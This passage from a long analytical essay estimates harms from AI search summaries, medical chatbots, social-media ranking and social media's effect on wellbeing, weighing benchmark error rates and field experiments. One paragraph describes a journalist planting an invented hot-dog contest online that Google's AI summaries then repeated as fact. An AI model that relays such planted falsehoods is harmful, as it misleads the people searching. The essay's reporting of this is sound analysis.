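A year earlier, Search Engine Roundtable had put the share at 13% to 20%, and Pew Research Center found 18% in March 2025. If the benchmark error rates held in ordinary use, Google gave 2 to 3 wrong overviews per 100 searches in mid-2025 and about 4 per 100 in mid-2026. The number of wrong overviews would have risen even though accuracy improved, because Google showed overviews much more often.

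### Benchmark error and error in use

With 4,326 questions, sampling error is less than one percentage point. The larger problem is that the 9% was measured on SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, so its error rates are higher than on a random selection of factual questions.

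Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same, within about 3 percentage points, on a version of SimpleQA that Google had fact-checked. But 3 points is a third of a 9% error rate. The reply also doesn't address the objection about what people search for, because Google's version is made up of about a quarter of the original SimpleQA questions.

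Many real searches have no factual answer to get wrong, such as when someone types a shop's name to find its website, and Google shows fewer overviews for those. Pew Research Center found overviews on 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more, so searches with an overview probably resemble SimpleQA more than the average search does. They could still be much easier to answer than SimpleQA's questions. If the true error rate were 1% and 43% of searches showed an overview, Google would give about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour, a twentieth of the 51 million.

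The benchmark also misses some errors caused by false information planted online. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast co-host, published a post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he came first. A day later, Google named him as the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google says most such examples involve searches nobody would really make, but the benchmark can't be used to measure how often people plant false information, because its questions are about settled facts.

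The total also depends on what counts as a failure. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if other statements in it were wrong. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Counting all the others as failures would raise the failure rate from 9% to 61% and the total almost sevenfold. An unsupported answer can be true, though it is harder to check. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* confuses incorrect answers with unsupported ones, giving 9–15% as the share of search results with "incorrect or unsupported" answers. Those percentages are the rates of incorrect answers alone on benchmark questions.

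### Who believes a wrong answer, and what they would have read instead

A wrong overview usually does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants judged factual claims before and after reading an AI response that was always right. Agreement with the AI rose from 63% to 80%, a net gain equal to nearly half of the initial disagreement. The experiment didn't test wrong answers, which might persuade fewer people because some readers would know better.

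People may not notice that a summary has influenced them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries, yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them as stronger. Some were swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Google's advice to double-check its answers might therefore do little for readers who already feel sceptical. Still, in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries changed attitudes and intentions more among people who trusted AI than among people who didn't.

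Few people check AI summaries against other pages. Chandler cites Pew data in which users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. The searches in the two groups differed, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. Some users may also not click because an error wouldn't matter to them. For example, one overview that Oumi found to be wrong said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, which would matter to very few people.

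The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. In the museum example, they might not have, because the Wikipedia page that the overview cited gave both years. Suppose Google shows 2.25 trillion overviews a year and 9% of them are wrong. If searchers would otherwise have gotten a wrong answer 7% of the time, overviews add 45 billion wrong answers a year. If they would have gotten one 12% of the time, overviews prevent 67.5 billion.

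### Severe errors in medical advice

Medical mistakes are more likely to hurt someone than other factual mistakes, and researchers have graded them by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) took its cases from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. Physicians picked cases with enough detail and clinical significance, altered them to protect patients' identities, and kept 100 that specialists approved, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

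A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, with three physicians per action. An answer contains an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe. In one case, a cancer patient had reacted badly to an infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. A stronger answer recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, while a weaker one, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed a slower infusion with extra medication.

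In the July 2026 version, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the AI system. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, separates the systems into two groups:

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Four tools made for clinicians | 2.9–5.4% |
| General language models | 8.9–24.6% |
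| Doing nothing | 37% |

AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the company's own LiSA as the tool with the 2.9% rate, but the differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. The correlations that Wu and colleagues report imply that the benchmark's 1,100 items carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases, because a model that fails on a case tends to fail on its variants too.

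Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Their harm is harder to estimate than that of bad recommendations, because a doctor may order the missing test anyway. The automated grader also often marked a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. But an answer that leaves out a vital step looks as complete as one that includes it, and a patient at home has no specialist to notice the gap.

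### Why 10% of cases is not 10% of health questions

A system with a 10% severe-error rate on NOHARM would make 100,000 severe errors per million cases like those in the benchmark. But these cases had puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist, and the selection then favoured clinically significant ones. Doing nothing had a 37% severe-error rate on them, whereas ignoring a typical question about a mild cold would rarely put anyone in danger. If 1 in 200 health questions were as serious as a NOHARM case and the rest carried no risk of a severe error, the same system would make 500 severe errors per million questions. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as real-world event rates.

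Even the ranking of systems depends on the questions. Palmer describes a *Nature Medicine* study from NYU in which general models beat two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI. In a later comparison that used questions supplied by OpenEvidence, physicians preferred its answers to those of three general models. Jean Feng, who led the later study, thought the choice of questions and how they were scored might explain the disagreement.

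The benchmark questions also come from doctors, who know which symptoms and test results to mention, while patients often don't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or any source they liked.

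On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control group. Some users left out important details, and some didn't act on correct suggestions. An estimate based on the models' own scores would have missed most of the failures to name a relevant condition and about a fifth of the wrong choices of action. Blaming the chatbot for every mistake would have ignored that the control group did no better.

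The participants were not ill, and developers have since replaced all three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Newer models may ask better questions, but people may still not use their advice. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 but often left out its good recommendations, and they still scored below leading models alone.

The best evidence from ordinary care also concerns clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients were not significantly more or less likely to report feeling better. Several researchers told Palmer that this was a strong example of research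 on real outcomes, although OpenAI's involvement raises a conflict of interest. The study doesn't show what happens when a patient asks a chatbot without a clinician involved.

### Serious harm per million health questions

The range below is for members of the public using a general chatbot. It comes from the earlier formula, with the failure rate split into two parts.

| Factor | Low | High | Basis |
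|---|---|---|---|
| Questions as serious as a NOHARM case | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Assumed |
| Severe error in the answer to such a question | 8.9% | 24.6% | Measured on NOHARM; assumed to apply to the public's questions |
| The person relies on the answer and nobody corrects it | 5% | 30% | Assumed |
| Serious harm follows | 5% | 20% | Assumed |

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.2 serious harms per million questions, and multiplying all the high values gives 148. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 1 to 31 per million, with a middle estimate of about 6. At an assumed 10 million health questions a day, the middle estimate is about 21,000 serious harms a year.

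These figures don't yet subtract the harms that would have happened without the chatbot. If we assume the same people would otherwise have suffered 3 serious harms per million questions, because some would have seen a doctor sooner, the chatbot adds about 10,000 serious harms a year. If we instead assume 9 per million, because more people would have ignored their symptoms, it prevents about 12,000 a year.

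A trial could hardly settle this by counting serious harms, because distinguishing a rate of 6 per million from 3 per million would take roughly 9 million questions in each group. It could much more easily measure whether people choose the right course of action. With one scenario per person, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 44% to 49% in the share who choose correctly. Researchers would then have to estimate how many wrong choices lead to serious harm, perhaps from hospital records.

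## Estimating harm from recommender systems

A social media feed has no correct order for its posts, so nobody can judge it in quite the way a specialist can judge whether a chatbot gave the wrong advice about a drug. A recommender system has a target, usually some measure of how much people use the product, and it can do harm while hitting that target exactly.

### How ranking works

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how a particular user will react to each post. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

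In 2023, Twitter published the weights it gave to predicted engagements when ranking posts. No major platform had done so before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter also released its code, which revealed less than the weights did. The trained models and the data behind them stayed private, so outsiders could not run the system to see which posts it favoured. X, as Twitter is now called, still describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

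In Twitter's 2023 ranking algorithm, the weight for a reply applies to the chance that this user will reply, not to the replies a post has already received. A 0.1% chance of a reply adds as much to the score as a 2.7% chance of a retweet. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* summed this up by equating one reply with 27 retweets, which is easy to misread as a comparison of counts. Replies are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the order of posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of X's more recent code, makes the same point about reports of abuse, which have a very large negative weight.

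The weights can matter more than the posts. In this invented example, the original weights are 10 for a click, 10 for a reply and 0.02 for each second of viewing, so the wedding photo scores 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.3.

| Post | Chance of click | Chance of reply | Expected viewing time | Score with original weights | Reply weight raised to 50 | Viewing weight raised to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
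| Friend's wedding photo | 30% | 2% | 5 seconds | **3.3** | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Guide to new rent rules | 12% | 1% | 40 seconds | 2.1 | 2.5 | **5.3** |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 10% | 8% | 10 seconds | 2.0 | **5.2** | 2.8 |

The photo comes first under the original weights. Raising the weight on replies moves the insult from last place to first, and raising the weight on viewing time instead puts the rent guide first. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

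### Counting harm when nothing has malfunctioned

If a recommender that maximises replies shows people a harmful insult, any fault lies in the choice to maximise replies. Fixing errors in the model won't help, because better predictions would only make it better at finding insults that people reply to.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) audited Twitter by comparing the posts its engagement-maximising algorithm chose with those in a chronological feed, which shows the newest first. The algorithm's choices were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. Users rated its choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they preferred the political posts in the chronological feed, rating the algorithm's 0.18 standard deviations lower.

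An estimator therefore needs a different kind of failure rate. One option is to count harmful items:

added harmful views = users × items seen per user × (share harmful with this ranking − share harmful with another order)

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) provides most of the inputs for estimating harm on X. The researchers used an AI model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Before the experiment began, these made up 10.6% of the posts participants saw, or about 17 of an average of 158 a day. If we assume that they would have made up 8% of a chronological feed, the ranking was responsible for only about four of the 17. The participants' feeds also contained a fair amount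 of politics, so the average user probably sees fewer of these posts.

Researchers can also measure the average effect of the ranking by giving similar people different feeds and comparing them afterwards. This avoids having to decide which posts are harmful, and it can detect harm from a long run of individually harmless posts, such as videos that keep somebody awake. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people, and the study has to measure an outcome that matters.

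### Two early Facebook experiments

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook tested what a small average effect might add up to. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how the company showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 people got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message.

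Researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. A message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The version without pictures had an estimated effect of 0.00, so showing it to 60 million people might not have changed turnout.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people who saw it and 280,000 from close friends whom those people influenced. The 60,000 is well below 0.39% of 60 million, or 234,000, because they counted only the kind of users they could match to voting records.

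Even with 61 million participants, the estimate is imprecise. Its precision depends on the size of the smallest group in the comparison, and if the researchers matched the control group to voting records at the same rate as everyone else, they had records for only about 63,000 people in it. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. Scaling the total in proportion gives a range of 9,000 to 110,000 direct votes.

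The effect on friends is less certain. In simulations where the message had no influence on friends, chance alone produced apparent effects of up to about 200,000 votes in either direction. The estimate of 280,000 is outside that range, but not by much, and it makes up four fifths of the published total. The researchers also admit their cut-off for a "close friend" was arbitrary.

The Facebook voting experiment is good evidence that a platform can change what people do offline by an amount too small for almost any ordinary study to detect. However, extra votes are not a harm, and the experiment added a message to the feed without changing how Facebook ranked the other posts.

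The second experiment is better known for the complaints about it. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' feeds to see whether this changed what those users posted. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 and treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor, Verma, replied that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

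The experiment involved 689,003 people. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so at that pace a typical person would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. Hiding positive posts also increased users' negative words by 0.001 standard deviations, the smallest effect in the experiment. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even this was "not negligible" at Facebook's scale, because it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

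That total counts emotional expressions, which is very different from counting people made unhappy. The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "not happy" could count as positive. People may also copy the tone of what they read without feeling any different. The researchers doubted that copying explained the whole effect, because hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words, but they did not measure mood directly. Multiplying the result by Facebook's reach does not fix these measurement problems.

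### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a more ambitious set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave consenting users of both platforms a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

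*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) tested the echo chamber theory that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. The experiment cut the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for 23,377 Facebook users over three months. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes another experiment that removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also had no significant effect on polarization.

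These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook's ranking was rapidly making Americans hate each other. However, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and a smaller shift could still matter across the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the US. If attitudes follow a bell curve and the most extreme 2.5% of people count as extremists, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would add about 1.5 million extremists. The experiment can't exclude a shift of that size, though it gives no reason to think one happened.

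The comparison was also a problem, because the control group did not have Facebook's usual algorithm for part of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during roughly the same period.

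Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but the emergency changes may have caused much of that gap. The two studies define "untrustworthy" differently, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. Still, someone estimating the harm from Facebook's ordinary ranking can't assume these few months were typical.

### Reranking and switching feeds on X

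More recent experiments on X did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues had people install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. The extension made no changes for three days, then for a week it moved hostile political posts down for some participants and added them for others. The 1,256 people who completed the study rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

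Moving hostile posts down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Participants reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feeds, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment.

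The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. The estimated effect of removing 91% of hostile posts was about as large as that of adding 23%. If these estimates are roughly right, harm may not rise in proportion to the number of hostile posts. Someone who assumes that each hostile post does equal damage could then badly misjudge the benefit of removing half of them.

It is also unclear how to convert degrees into harm. A 2-degree change across 100 million people comes to 200 million "person-degrees", but that total can't be converted into harm without evidence of how colder feelings affect behavior, such as refusing to hire supporters of the other party or excusing violence against them.

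In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X actually used. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. For some users this meant switching feeds, and the results depended on which feed they switched to. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their original feed.

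| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and that some users then followed those activists. These users would keep seeing the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. This would also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant change in attitudes in 2020, since their experiment only switched the algorithm off.

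Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm. Only 24% of participants had been using that feed, which users must actively select. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not adjust for personality.

Neither switch affected hostility between the parties. This result is compatible with the reranking experiment, which changed the amount of hostile content directly, because X's chronological feed may also contain plenty of hostility. If so, hostile posts do harm, but the ranking adds little to that harm.

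A move to the right is not a harm in itself, and many people would welcome it. Anyone who counts it as one needs a reason, perhaps that a single company can shift the opinions of millions of people without their noticing. For every million people like those who switched the algorithm on, about 55,000 more would consider the Trump investigations unacceptable, with a confidence interval of 8,000 to 102,000. But most users were already on the algorithmic feed, and this experiment can't show how much their views changed when they first encountered it.

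### What experiments on individuals miss

Experiments that change one person's feed can underestimate the harm from ranking because everyone else's feed stays the same. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in 2020 still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. Writers also learn to post what the ranking rewards. Suppose 8% of posts on a platform are hostile before it introduces ranking, and the ranking raises the share people see to 10%. Politicians and publishers notice and become more hostile, until 12% of posts are hostile and the ranked feed shows 15%. A researcher who now gives one user a chronological feed will find a drop from 15% to 12% and attribute 3 points to the ranking. The full effect is 7 points, because without the ranking the share would still be 8%.

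To measure that, researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities that have little contact with one another and leave it changed long enough for writers to adapt. None of the experiments above did this.

In the 2020 experiment, some users with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommender systems. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing one ranked feed with a mixture of a chronological feed and other companies' ranked feeds. That is the right comparison for a decision about Facebook alone, but it may understate the effect of ranking across all platforms.

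Short experiments can also overstate harm. A change in feeling after a week may fade as people get used to the new feed, and the anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured during scrolling had apparently gone by the final survey. The 2020 experiments and the later ones on X also included only users in the United States, a country with many other sources of news. They provide almost no evidence about what ranking might do in a country where one platform dominates and an army is preparing to attack a minority.

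### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative.

The mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". But it did not estimate how much of the violence Facebook had caused. It asked for an independent investigation of that question and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech there.

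Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR found in 2018 that people had used the platform to incite violence, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. BSR put some of the blame on conditions outside the company's control, including weak laws and users' inexperience in judging what they read online.

Both reports are much stronger evidence about hosting and moderation than about ranking. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of a Buddhist one. People sent those messages directly to each other, so feed ranking did not deliver them. The army-linked accounts and pages that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers, who could have seen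 the same posts in a chronological feed.

Ranking may have helped those pages find followers, as it seems to have done for conservative activists on X. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Some of its best evidence was an internal company document from 2020 about a video of Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk. More than 70% of the video's views came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they watched something else. The document dates from three years after the worst violence and covers a single video, but it shows that recommendations could account for most of a hateful post's audience.

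Analysts can't add the contributions of ranking and moderation together, because the two overlap. If a hateful video gets a million views and 700,000 come from recommendations, switching off recommendations would prevent 700,000 views, while prompt removal would prevent all one million. Adding the two gives 1.7 million, which counts the 700,000 recommended views twice. An analyst has to choose one change and estimate what would have happened if Facebook had made only that change.

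The army might well have carried out its 2017 campaign in Myanmar without Facebook, but there is no good way to know. Attacks in Rakhine State had already driven more than 100,000 people, most of them Rohingya, from their homes in 2012, when hardly anyone in the country was online. Yet if ranking was responsible for even 1% of the deaths in the 2017 campaign, that would be about 100 people, and no survey of average attitudes among American users could have detected that harm.

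## Judging small average effects: social media and wellbeing

Research on social media and mental health also mostly measures average effects, which are usually small, often less than 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers disagree about whether these effects are real and, if so, whether they matter.

### From a small shift to millions of people

Suppose distress scores follow a bell curve, and 10% of people score above the threshold for poor mental health. That threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's distress rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.18 standard deviations above the new average, and 11.9% of people score above it. That is about 19 million more people per billion.

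Each of those 19 million people was already close to the threshold and got only slightly worse, as did everyone else. Describing them as healthy people whom the shift made ill would be misleading.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. The results can be very different if the same average rise comes from a tenth of the population each rising by a full standard deviation.

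| Who gets worse | Share beyond the threshold | Extra people per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.1 SD | 11.9% | 19 million |
| A random tenth, by 1 SD | 12.9% | 29 million |
| The tenth just below the threshold, by 1 SD | 20% | 100 million |
| The tenth already beyond it, by 1 SD | 10% | 0 |

The last case is arguably the worst of the four, because 100 million people who were already struggling get much worse, yet the number of people beyond the threshold doesn't change. Counting cases can also miss milder suffering. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites American survey data suggesting that up to three quarters of the social disability related to depression occurs in people who score below the usual threshold.

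Real distress scores may not follow a bell curve either. According to *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades*, they follow an exponential pattern except at the low end. On an exponential curve with the same standard deviation, fewer people are just below the threshold, so a shift of 0.1 would add about 10.5 million people per billion instead of 19 million.

### Many people at small risk

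The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose proposed in 1985 that a large group of people at small or moderate risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk, as *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* explains. In one of his examples, mothers aged 40 or over were about 20 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, compared with 13% for the older mothers.

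Rose described what he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part, so few people have much reason to bother.

He and Simon Day then tested whether averages and extreme cases move together. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) compared 52 populations in 32 countries. Populations with higher average alcohol consumption tended to have a larger share of heavy drinkers, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.94 between average body mass index and obesity, and 0.85 between average blood pressure and hypertension. *Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community* (Anderson, Huppert and Rose, 1993) found a similarly close relationship for psychological distress among 6,317 people in Britain.

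These results make it more plausible that a whole distribution can shift, but they don't show what shifts it. Rose's argument applies to social media only if using it adds a little risk for a lot of people, since a large number of users doesn't produce added cases on its own.

### What the two sides claim

The fullest recent case against social media appears in the World Happiness Report, an annual publication on wellbeing. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) say openly that they are arguing for the prosecution, and they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable account wins. They are confident that social media isn't safe for adolescents now. They argue separately that it probably helped cause the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s, but accept that this is harder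 to show.

Haidt and Rausch put most weight on heavy users, girls, effects on whole groups of friends, and the number of people affected. The psychologist Jean Twenge has made a similar case, partly by reanalysing her opponents' data.

Those opponents include Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who analysed three large datasets in 2019 and considered the associations "too small to warrant policy change". Candice Odgers argues that when researchers find a link over time, it is because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Chris Ferguson pooled experiments in which people cut down on social media and concluded that the results undermine claims of cause and effect.

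Researchers disagree partly about which outcomes to study. A 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Twenge and her colleagues likewise found larger associations in Orben and Przybylski's data when they looked only at social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. The typical association was −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys.

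Haidt and Rausch object that the combined measures hide the harm, which is fair if the question is whether social media causes depression. But an estimate of the net effect on people's lives should also count friendship and enjoyment, and choosing only the outcomes with the worst results would bias it. The Happier Lives Institute rejects Haidt and Rausch's choice of outcomes for this reason in *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026), although it also suspects that social media does a lot of harm.

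The two sides can also describe the same correlation very differently. A correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2% of the variation in depression. But if that correlation were entirely causal and 10% of people overall were beyond the threshold, about 12.3% of people whose social media use was one standard deviation above average would be beyond it, compared with 7.7% of people whose use was one standard deviation below.

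Expert bodies have not resolved the dispute. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources.

### Does heavy use come before depression?

Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65, and about a quarter of them were heavy users.

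If heavy use caused that whole difference, and all the other girls had the same risk as the lightest users, it would account for about 29% of depression in girls that age. If it caused only a fifth of the difference, it would account for about 6%. The survey can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because girls who are already depressed may spend more time on social media as a result.

Following the same people over time helps a little in showing which way the link runs. One study of 6,595 American adolescents found that heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch list several others with similar results, and argue that the three studies Odgers cited don't support her claim that the link runs only from poor mental health to social media use. They also acknowledge a 2025 study by Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues in which use did not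 predict later symptoms in either sex.

Even a consistent pattern over time wouldn't prove that social media was the cause. Losing her friends could lead a girl both to spend more time online that month and to become depressed the next.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, before it admitted the general public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with about 360,000 responses to a national student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not.

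Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of students with depression by 2 percentage points, from a starting level of 25%. The bell-curve method gives a rise of 2.8 points, which is close but too high.

This is strong evidence that the average effect was causal, because students' moods are unlikely to have determined when Facebook reached their college. Mental health also showed no sign of diverging between the colleges before Facebook arrived. But Facebook in 2005 had no news feed, and students used it on computers, not phones, so the effect today could be larger or smaller.

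Braghieri and colleagues also calculated that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. That figure assumes, among other things, that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with use. The researchers call these assumptions strong, and their own finding that students exposed for longer were worse off casts doubt on the second.

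### Paying people to leave

Researchers can test how newer versions of these platforms affect users by paying people to stop using them. In a trial published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and others paid people to leave Facebook for a month. Braghieri and colleagues report that leaving reduced how depressed participants felt by 0.09 standard deviations.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, part of the 2020 election project with Meta. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

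| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in overall emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Improvement in depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Improvement in anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |

The overall Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had tested. Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) took its title from the question of whether these effects are large. Allcott and colleagues describe the average change across both platforms and all three feelings as equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

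As in the chronological-feed experiment, participants largely switched to other apps. Those apps took up all the time participants saved by not using Instagram and about three quarters of the time they saved by not using Facebook, so the trial may understate the harm from social media as a whole.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trial, and those who agreed to leave for $25 a week may have been unusually ready for a break. Even so, a randomized comparison is much more reliable than a correlation. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, so neither side of the debate can tell from a correlation whether the true effect is larger or smaller.

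### Why the pooled experiments disagree

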